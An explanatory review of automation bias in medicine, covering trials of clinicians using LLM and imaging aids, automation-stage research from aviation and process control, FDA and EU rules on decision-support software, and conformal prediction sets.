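*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's six. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70%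 of physicians consulted the recommendations.

The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the adjusted gap would be about 28 points on the other three. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

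The *Trust or Verify?* protocol treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap again combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a more informative simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved alone.

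A 2026 pilot study of mammography by Yan Chen and colleagues offers some of the clearest evidence on errors of omission. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

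Eye tracking showed that readers paid slightly less attention to the missed cancers when they used the tool. Their gaze settled 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each pause was about 0.02 seconds shorter with it. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at some of the tumours and decided that an unmarked area was probably harmless.

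Wrong marks did much less damage. In cases where the tool marked an area that was not cancer, readers correctly cleared 39% of patients with the tool and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did after the tool marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. All readers worked unaided first, so differences between the two sessions may explain some of the changes. The tool was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a useful product would be.

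Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) checked whether doctors in a randomised trial had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's assistance, and the two sets did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of all the notes could miss an effect limited to the few patients about whom the chatbot was wrong.

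### What reduces the bias

Asking clinicians to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's is a common proposal, but it does not eliminate automation bias. A doctor who has already written "heart failure" will at least notice that the software suggests pneumonia. Yet in the four before-and-after studies in Goddard's review, clinicians answered before they used the aid and still abandoned a correct answer in 6% to 11% of cases.

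The trial by Everett and colleagues tried both orders but measured overall performance, so it does not show which order protects better against the AI's errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes changes of mind easier to see. Doctors look at a chest X-ray and state whether a lung has collapsed, then see the AI's annotation and state whether they would order a CT scan. Because the two questions differ, a doctor can change her mind about the scan without changing her diagnosis. None of these studies gives a figure for how much judging first reduces the bias. The clearest benefit of judging first is that it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice, which a hospital can use to count harmful switches.

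Training has had mixed results. In Goddard's review, it reduced complacency more reliably than automation bias. One study found fewer errors of commission after training, and another found no effect. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent physicians from following flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the advice might have had a worse effect without the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also trained all 60 of its participants, so it cannot isolate the effect of training.

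Clinicians may not notice when an aid has misled them, which makes training harder. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were associated with its misleading effect. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

Explanations have done little to reduce automation bias in the medical experiments. The gain of about 2 points in Jabbour and colleagues' study was not statistically significant, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation can be convincing even when the advice is wrong. Explanations are most useful when checking them is easier than solving the case unaided, for example when a tool cites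 a blood result that the doctor can look up.

Warnings tied to the individual case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the advice contained serious deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

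The physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is roughly half the gap that flawed advice produced in the Pakistani trial, though the two trials used different models and participants, so the comparison is loose. The researchers introduced the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so the trial cannot show which helped. The ratings also depend on other models detecting the errors, and those models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than mistakes that several models share.

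Screen design and the working environment also affect automation bias. Goddard cites a study by Berner and colleagues in which clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently. Two other studies found that making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. A third found that outside pressure had no effect, but that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors.

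### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also ignore correct advice from decision aids. Goddard notes that medical researchers have studied this under-reliance far more deliberately than over-reliance, and links it to people's general tendency to favour their own opinion over others' advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone, so at least some of them must have failed to use good answers the model could have given them.

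Under-reliance can cause more errors in total than over-reliance because good aids are usually right. In the example of 1,000 cases, clinicians using the aid are wrong in 72 of the 900 cases where the aid is right, and in 50 of the 100 where it is wrong. The aid alone would be right in 900 cases, 22 more than the clinicians who use it.

The same pattern appears in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, although it is famous for showing over-reliance. The inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating about 20% of the time even when the suggested category was correct. If they responded the same way to an aid that was wrong for only 10 of every 100 mammograms, they would misclassify about 18 mammograms despite correct suggestions and about 8 after wrong ones.

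Measures against automation bias can therefore backfire if they make clinicians more sceptical of all advice. For example, an aid might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If a general warning raises clinicians' accuracy on those 100 cases from 50% to 70% but lowers it on the other 900 from 92% to 89%, they gain 20 correct answers and lose 27. Appropriate reliance means following an aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a good remedy must help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The trial of accuracy ratings reports one score across all its cases, half of which had flawed advice. With an aid that is wrong only 10% of the time, even a small increase in rejected correct advice could cancel the benefit.

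### Over-reliance and the number of outputs

Evidence that clinicians over-rely on an aid does not establish that they do so because its output is a single number. To establish that, researchers would have to vary the number of outputs and keep everything else the same. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist one suggested category, so their results show that a single output can mislead, but not whether the radiologists would have done better with a probability for each category.

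Outputs more detailed than a single score can also mislead people. In the Pakistani trial, the errors were in a language model's diagnostic recommendations rather than a score. Chen and colleagues' mammography tool could mark several areas on one image, each with its own score, and readers still missed cancers that it had not marked.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* reports a small Japanese trial in which 22 physicians had up to two minutes to read each of 16 written cases and write down up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in only eight of the cases. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a later analysis of the same trial, shows that 70% of the diagnoses from physicians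 with the list were on it, compared with 55% from those without. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate. A list of ten diagnoses can therefore influence physicians without making them more accurate, although the trial did not compare the list with a single suggestion.

Several researchers still expect richer outputs to help. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. Janhonen and colleagues describe an ECG study whose researchers recommended showing several possible diagnoses, to make it more likely that the right one is included and to keep ECG readers alert. The trial of accuracy ratings gives this idea some support, since physicians did better with an extra number beside the advice. But physicians could also use that number to see which advice to distrust, and a second number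 without such a signal might not have the same effect.

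## Showing information or recommending an action

Most of the experiments on automation bias varied whether the advice was right but not the form it took, so they can't show whether clinicians are safer with a description of the patient than with an instruction. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have tested that difference by giving some people an aid that only describes the situation and others an aid that also recommends a response.

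### Four stages of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages, according to which part of a person's work the machine takes over. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) calls this model one of the most recognised of its kind. The examples in this table apply it to medicine.

| Stage | What the machine does | Clinical example |
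|---|---|---|
| **Acquiring information** | Collects data or draws attention to some of it | A monitor highlights an abnormal heart rate |
| **Analysing information** | Combines the data into an assessment | "Risk of malignancy 20%" |
| **Selecting an action** | Proposes or chooses a response | "Start antibiotics" |
| **Carrying out the action** | Does it | A pump changes the dose of a drug |

A machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. When it helps to select an action, it may offer several options, act on one unless a person objects, or decide alone. The stages are largely independent, so a doctor can choose a treatment unaided after a computer has made the diagnosis. Researchers say the "degree of automation" rises when an aid covers a later stage or does more within a stage.

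A bare risk score and a list of diagnoses with probabilities both belong to the analysis stage, because they describe the patient without recommending a response. If people do worse with recommendations than with descriptions, that is evidence about moving from analysis to recommendation, but it doesn't support replacing a single probability with several.

In this scheme, the number of outputs is partly related to how directive an aid is. At the selection stage, an aid that names one treatment is more automated than one that offers several, because it leaves the clinician less to decide. At the analysis stage, the relation can be reversed. Manzey and colleagues rank an alarm that identifies a specific problem as more automated than one that signals only that something is wrong. By that reasoning, a list of likely diagnoses is more automated than a "high risk" flag, although it contains more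 quantities.

### Pilots with wrong advice about ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane require different responses, and a pilot can partly tell them apart by how the aircraft moves. Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for this problem in a simulator in 2001. A status display showed which kind of icing was present, and a command display also recommended a response. Nine pilots used the status display, nine used the command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches with icing. Between approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

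Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, and the loss was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. Manzey and colleagues explain that the pilots' main error was following the aid even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

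The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of a recommendation, because pilots with the command display received the same assessment of the ice as the others, plus an instruction. The instruction did not protect them when both it and the assessment were wrong. But each group contained only nine people, and a pilot on approach has very little time to reconsider, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a calculator about a statin can order another blood test and decide next month.

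Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 in military command decisions. They compared an aid that organised information with three aids that gave increasing help with the decision itself. All four improved performance when they were accurate. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than having no aid, especially when the aid recommended a single best decision. This result concerns the number of options as well as the stage, so it is somewhat closer to the dispute about clinical outputs. It suggests that recommending a single action is riskier than less directive help when the aid is wrong, but the study did not compare one probability with several.

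### What 18 experiments add

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, including the two just described, that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. One aid ranked above another if people did significantly better with it, and the two tied if the difference was not significant. They then calculated how closely the ranks for performance followed the ranks for automation. A correlation of +1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

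| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve ordinary performance but worsen performance when the automation failed. In six of the experiments, some participants had an aid that only analysed information, while others had one that also helped to select an action. The trade-off was much stronger in these six, at +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become most vulnerable when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. They suggested that people stay more aware of what is going on when they choose the action themselves.

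This is the best-known evidence for showing clinicians information and letting them decide what to do, but it is weaker than the correlation of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin laboratory where Onnasch and Manzey worked. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, so it is a hypothesis for new experiments to test.

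A breakdown in the meta-analysis meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the whole task by hand, as hospital staff would if their software went down. The more common danger in medicine is a tool that keeps working and gives a wrong answer. Onnasch and colleagues counted errors made by following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

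In one of the two Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to look after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft, where valves could leak and sensors could fail. One group worked without help. A second received a diagnosis of each fault, a third also received a list of actions, and a fourth had a system that carried out the actions once the student approved them. Only the fourth group had trouble taking over by hand when the system failed. But automation bias appeared in all three aided groups, so a diagnosis alone was enough to mislead students, and adding a recommendation did not clearly make the bias worse.

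Earlier studies with the same simulation indicate how this happens. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another, and most of them had not checked it properly. Of the people who opened all the necessary readings, only a minority still made the error. A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues found that people made this error because they did not look at the contradictory information, looked at it and dismissed it, or looked at it without taking it in. The last of these may also explain why readers in the mammography pilot missed cancers despite spending almost as long looking at them.

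Higher automation sometimes makes people more careful. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that would also carry them out unless the operator vetoed them. Participants with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it failed. But they also had a fixed time to veto a repair, and practice affected the results, so the cause is uncertain.

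In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of nuclear power plants, doubt that the trade-off applies in complex workplaces. The meta-analysis offers some support for their doubts, because students took part in 14 of its 18 experiments and only three experiments used experts. Participants typically spent a short time with one aid and one or two other tasks. A hospital doctor works with many systems at once, knows some of them well, and can ask a nurse or a pharmacist whether an instruction looks wrong. Those colleagues may catch errors that a student working alone would miss, but they may also assume that someone else has already checked.

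### Recommendations to prevent nausea

Two medical studies suggest the opposite of the icing experiment's result. Both used a model that predicts a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after an operation, and both looked at the decision to give preventive drugs (antiemetics).

The first, *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (Kappen and colleagues, 2014), reports a cluster-randomised trial of 12,032 patients at University Medical Center Utrecht. Anaesthetists in one group saw each patient's predicted risk on the screen, without advice on what to do about it. Those in the other group worked as usual.

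Kappen and colleagues found that showing anaesthetists a patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting led them to give about twice as many preventive antiemetics (rate ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.6 to 2.4), and the difference grew with the predicted risk. But 41% of these anaesthetists' patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.87 to 1.1). Starting from 43%, that interval corresponds to an incidence of roughly 40% to 45%.

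In the second study, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015), Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues added a specific treatment recommendation to the predicted risk. They call showing only the risk "assistive" and adding a recommendation "directive". With the recommendation, anaesthetists again gave more preventive treatment, and this time fewer patients had nausea and vomiting. The benefit was greatest among high-risk patients.

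Only the first of these studies was randomised, although people sometimes describe both as trials. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, a later paper by the same group, explains that the second was a before-and-after study, which compared patients treated before the recommendations appeared with patients treated afterwards. If the hospital had also changed its anaesthetic drugs or its usual mix of operations between the two periods, the incidence might have fallen without any recommendations. The second study also had no group that saw the risk alone while another saw it with advice. The claim that the recommendation made the difference therefore depends on comparing two studies with different designs.

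The claim is still plausible. The first trial may have failed because the anaesthetists changed their prescribing too little, because the model picked out patients who would not respond to the drugs, or because the drugs worked less well in ordinary practice than in research. The later fall in nausea makes the first explanation more likely, since the same model and the same kind of treatment apparently worked once anaesthetists followed a definite plan.

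Doubling the number of drugs can have little effect if anaesthetists gave few to begin with. Suppose the average rose from one drug for every four patients to one for every two, and each drug cut a patient's risk of nausea by a quarter. For a patient with a 43% risk, one drug would lower that risk by about 11 percentage points. Only one extra patient in four would receive a drug, so the overall incidence would fall by less than 3 percentage points, which is within the range the trial could not rule out.

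A recommendation could increase the effect by specifying how many drugs to give. If each drug cuts the remaining risk by a quarter, a 60% risk falls to 45% with one drug, 34% with two and 25% with three. An anaesthetist who sees "60%" may feel that one drug is enough. Advice to give two or three removes the uncertainty about how many to give, but it also includes a judgement about how much medication the patient should accept to avoid feeling sick. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that a hospital free of postoperative nausea would have to use antiemetics more liberally and set lower risk thresholds.

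### Why the results differ

Sarter and Schroeder deliberately gave some pilots wrong information and measured how much it harmed their performance. Kappen and colleagues gave anaesthetists predictions from a model they had already validated and measured average patient outcomes. These results are compatible, because a recommendation can improve average performance and still do more harm than a description when it is wrong.

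Which effect matters more depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose people choose correctly in the following percentages of cases:

| | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong | Average if the aid is wrong in 10% of cases | Average if it is wrong in 35% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Description only** | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 76.3% |
| **Description and recommendation** | 92% | 40% | 86.8% | 73.8% |

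The recommendation gives the better average result as long as the aid is wrong in fewer than about 26% of cases. A simulator study in which the aid is very often wrong will therefore tend to favour descriptions, while a study of a reliable model in routine care will tend to favour recommendations, and both findings can be correct.

The harm an error could cause also matters. An unnecessary antiemetic may cause side effects, but the wrong response to ice can bring down an aircraft. In medicine, wrongly advising a clinician to stop anticoagulants or send home a patient with chest pain is closer to the icing example.

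The nausea studies also differ from the icing study in how hard it is to act on correct information. A trained pilot who knows that there is ice on the tailplane should know the procedure, but an anaesthetist who knows that the risk of vomiting is 60% still has to decide how many drugs that risk justifies. The first trial suggests that many gave too little treatment even when they knew the risk. Recommendations are likely to help most when choosing the action is difficult and patients broadly agree about the outcome they want. Most people want to avoid vomiting after surgery, so a standard plan will seldom conflict with a patient's values, whereas patients deciding about anticoagulants may reasonably want opposite things.

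The Utrecht studies count against the stronger version of the claim, that software should never recommend anything, but not against the weaker version. The second display still showed clinicians the predicted risk next to the advice. Neither study tested showing a second risk, such as the chance of side effects from each drug.

### How the FDA drew the line in 2022

The United States wrote a version of this distinction into law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, decides how to interpret the exemption. Software must meet four criteria:

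1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or provides recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

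The third criterion caused the most dispute. In its guidance, the FDA (2022) interpreted it as covering software that offers information and options, but not software that gives a specific output or directive. Software that ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation could qualify, but software that selects a single treatment could not. Software that gives the probability of a specific disease, or a risk score for it, also failed the criterion because the agency treated both as specific outputs.

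The FDA based this reading partly on automation bias. It argued in its guidance that this bias may be more likely when software gives a user one answer than when it gives a list of options or complete information, because the user is more likely to accept a single answer without considering anything else. It also argued that the bias may be more likely in urgent decisions, when users lack time to look further.

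The FDA's criterion gave an odd result when judged by the four stages of automation. It excluded a probability of disease, which belongs to analysis and recommends no action, but allowed a ranked list of treatments, which belongs to action selection. The FDA said it was concerned about directing the doctor's judgement, but it sorted outputs mainly by how many there were. If Onnasch and colleagues are right about where the danger lies, a ranked list of treatments deserves at least as much scrutiny as a probability of disease.

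The FDA had little evidence for the rule. It supported its concern about automation bias with one 2004 conference paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. Clinical studies since then give much better evidence that the bias exists, but they do not show that a list prevents it. In the Japanese trial, doctors drew many of their diagnoses from a list of ten without becoming more accurate.

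### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The new version omits the sentence about risk scores and the argument that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. But under FDA (2026), software still fails the third criterion if it provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive.

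The FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not plan to enforce the device requirements against it. The table compares how the two versions treat some typical outputs, assuming the software meets the other criteria unless noted.

| Output | Stage | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
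|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Analysis | Regulated | Enforcement discretion |
| Ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Action selection | Exempt | Exempt |
| One specific antibiotic to consider | Action selection | Regulated | Enforcement discretion |
| Ranked list of diagnoses from a scan | Analysis | Regulated, because it analyses an image | Regulated, for the same reason |
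| Alarm for sepsis | Analysis | Regulated | Regulated |

Small changes would make either tool a focus of FDA oversight. The cardiovascular calculator would become one if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance. The antibiotic tool would become one if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. These conditions concern urgency and the quality of the inputs, and they apply however many quantities the software displays.

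The FDA text also gives the example of software that estimates the risks of death and complications separately after a lung transplant, at 90 days and at one year, to help with planning and shared decisions. This comes close to what critics of single scores want, as a patient could use the separate estimates to weigh survival against complications. Yet the FDA places it in the same category as a tool that names a single antibiotic, among functions for which it would exercise discretion.

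Risk scores fit the category badly. The FDA describes its examples as software that provides only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate, but a cardiovascular risk contains no recommendation. For the 58-year-old woman with a 6% risk, taking a statin and declining it could both be appropriate, depending on how she feels about daily tablets. Read literally, the exception would cover few decisions that depend on patients' preferences. The FDA's cardiovascular example shows that the agency intends a broader reading, at least for established risk factors and longer periods.

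The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, on independent review, but still argues that urgency makes the bias worse. It recommends that developers meet the criterion by describing the intended patients, the inputs, the data and methods behind the algorithm, and the results of validation studies. The output should also show relevant unknowns, such as a missing or unexpected input value.

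These recommendations overlap with the case for richer outputs, since following them would let a doctor see what the software took into account and where it may be unreliable. Offering a list of options does not by itself exempt software from regulation as a device, as one of the FDA's examples shows. The software in that example uses a patient's records and latest mammogram report to list several possible follow-up steps. The FDA still regulates it because the doctor cannot see exactly which inputs it used, how the developers separated their training and validation data, or which variables most influenced the list.

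The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available as appropriate. This advice fits the weaker version of the critics' claim, which allows the other quantities to be a click away, but it offers little support for putting everything on one screen.

Regulation cannot easily ensure that doctors who are able to review a recommendation independently will do so. In the spacecraft experiments, participants had access to the readings they needed to check the answer, but many did not open them. Similarly, a developer can satisfy the fourth criterion with a clear page of explanation that busy doctors never visit.

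### How much the revision changed

Lawyers disagree about how important the changes are. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see the changes as a broader reading of the exemption and part of a wider push towards deregulation. They worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift towards deregulation, because the agency did not change its interpretation of the statute. Cooley also sees no major change overall, although it calls the new treatment of single recommendations a significant departure.

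They also disagree about whether software with a single recommendation can fall outside the legal definition of a device. Cooley takes the revision to mean that it can. Gonzalez and Newberger think that such software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA has simply chosen not to regulate it. The general rule in the FDA's text supports Gonzalez and Newberger, but one new example gives Cooley's reading some support. In that example, the software tells a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. The FDA lists this function as not a device, although it looks very much like a single output.

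The difference matters in practice even if developers can sell the same products under either reading. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion. A hospital that buys a risk calculator under the present policy has no guarantee that the FDA won't regulate it later. The guidance is also non-binding.

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation, and the FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth. Removing urgency from the third criterion therefore does not exempt such software, although *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article on JD Supra, argues that removing automation bias and urgency from that criterion lets more software avoid regulation. The FDA's 6 January version still had some wording about urgency under the third criterion, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA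 deleted that wording on 29 January and called the change a minor correction.

Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, or when a decision becomes time-critical. Predicting an event within 24 hours counts as time-critical, and the lung transplant example shows that 90 days is acceptable. The guidance gives no general cutoff between them, so a developer whose model predicts readmission within a week would have to argue from examples.

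The revision makes a large practical difference to simple risk calculators and to single recommendations for decisions that are not urgent, but little difference to software that reads scans, analyses continuous signals or raises alarms. It also removes a regulatory incentive to turn one answer into a list. Under the 2022 rules, a developer could have added weak alternatives just to qualify for the exemption, without giving the doctor more useful information. Covington observes that the policy seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense.

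### European and American rules on disclosure

The European Union's AI Act also addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The same duty therefore covers a bare probability and an instruction, and the Act contains no preference for lists over single outputs.

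Most of this is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, which is how medical devices usually become high-risk. How much Article 14 will achieve depends on what developers do to keep users aware of automation bias. Simply telling users about it may not be enough, since the clinicians who denied that AI had misled them would probably have said they knew about it.

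American rules on electronic health records take a third approach by requiring information about the tool. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified record systems to give users access to a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it, how well it performed in validation, and the uses for which it is unsuitable. Developers must also disclose whether the output is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else, a distinction that the FDA's 2022 guidance blurred.

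In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements as part of a wider reduction in requirements for record systems. If the final rule does this, hospitals would have to ask vendors for the information themselves. The disclosures describe how a model performs across many patients, which helps a hospital decide whether to use it, but they do not give the doctor a second risk, a competing diagnosis or a measure of uncertainty for an individual patient.

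## Experiments that compare one number with richer outputs

Few researchers have directly tested whether doctors decide better after seeing a second risk, a competing diagnosis or a measure of uncertainty. Most studies compare a rich display with no aid, so any improvement could come from the model's predictions alone, not the extra quantities. The more useful experiments give people different outputs from the same model.

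### Seven probabilities or one for skin lesions

In the closest test, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues trained a neural network to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Three were cancers or their early forms, including melanoma, and four were benign, including ordinary moles. The network alone classified 80.3% of the standard test images correctly.

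The researchers recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, 56% of them board-certified dermatologists. Raters diagnosed batches of images alone and then with one of four kinds of support.

| Support | What the rater saw | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven probabilities** | The network's probability for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| **One probability** | The network's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
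| **Similar images** | Pictures of similar lesions with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| **Crowd opinion** | How often 511 earlier human raters chose each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

Raters took an average of 5.6 seconds without support, so the seven probabilities did not slow them down.

The same network produced the single probability and the seven probabilities, and neither output recommended an action. The comparison therefore avoids two common problems, differences in the model and in the stage of automation. But the raters had to choose one of seven diagnoses, and a probability of malignancy does not identify the diagnosis. A rater who sees "84% malignant" still has to choose among three diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the single probability may be useful for a yes/no decision, such as whether to biopsy.

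Seven probabilities could even be worse than one for deciding whether to biopsy a lesion. Suppose the network gives 45% to an ordinary mole, 15% to the other benign diagnoses combined, 25% to basal cell carcinoma, 10% to melanoma and 5% to the third malignant group. The most likely diagnosis is harmless, but the probability of malignancy is 40%, high enough for most people to want a biopsy. In the experiment, raters who changed their diagnosis switched almost exclusively to the network's top answer. Someone who decided about biopsies in the same way would not biopsy this lesion, whereas a display showing "40% malignant" would make the danger obvious.

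In one part of the study, dermatologists made new treatment decisions about suspicious lesions they had previously managed in person, without knowing they had seen the patients before. With the seven probabilities, they switched from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, and the researchers report no offsetting increase in errors on malignant ones. No group made these decisions with the malignancy figure alone, so the study lacks the comparison that would matter most for a biopsy.

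The researchers also tested what happened when the richer output was wrong. Where the network favoured the correct diagnosis, they rearranged its probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis came first. The 155 raters had a median gain in accuracy of 9.5% with the genuine probabilities and a median loss of 6.3% with the falsified ones. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable, even though the screen also showed probabilities for six other diagnoses. The researchers falsified only the diagnosis probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong malignancy figure would have done more or less harm.

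### How conformal prediction makes a shortlist

Seven probabilities fit on a screen, but many clinical problems have far more possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for reducing them to a shortlist, called a prediction set, that grows when the model is less sure. Its users choose in advance how often the set should contain the right answer, a proportion known as coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure, which works like this for a target of 80%:

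1. Developers collect reference patients whose diagnoses they know and whom they did not use to train the model. This example has nine.
2. For each patient, they take the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means the model did badly. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. They add one to the number of patients and multiply by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score, 0.70, becomes the cutoff.
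4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new patient 50% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 15% for pulmonary embolism, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 90%, the set contains only pneumonia.

The method works because, when all ten scores are put in order, the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to be in any of the ten places. Her score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains her diagnosis. The main attraction is that this argument does not require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated, and those of neural networks often are not.

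The guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose a hospital's sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions but only 45% of 100 patients with rare ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but a patient with a rare condition has only a 45% chance that her set includes it. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers mistakenly describe the method as giving a personalised measure of uncertainty.

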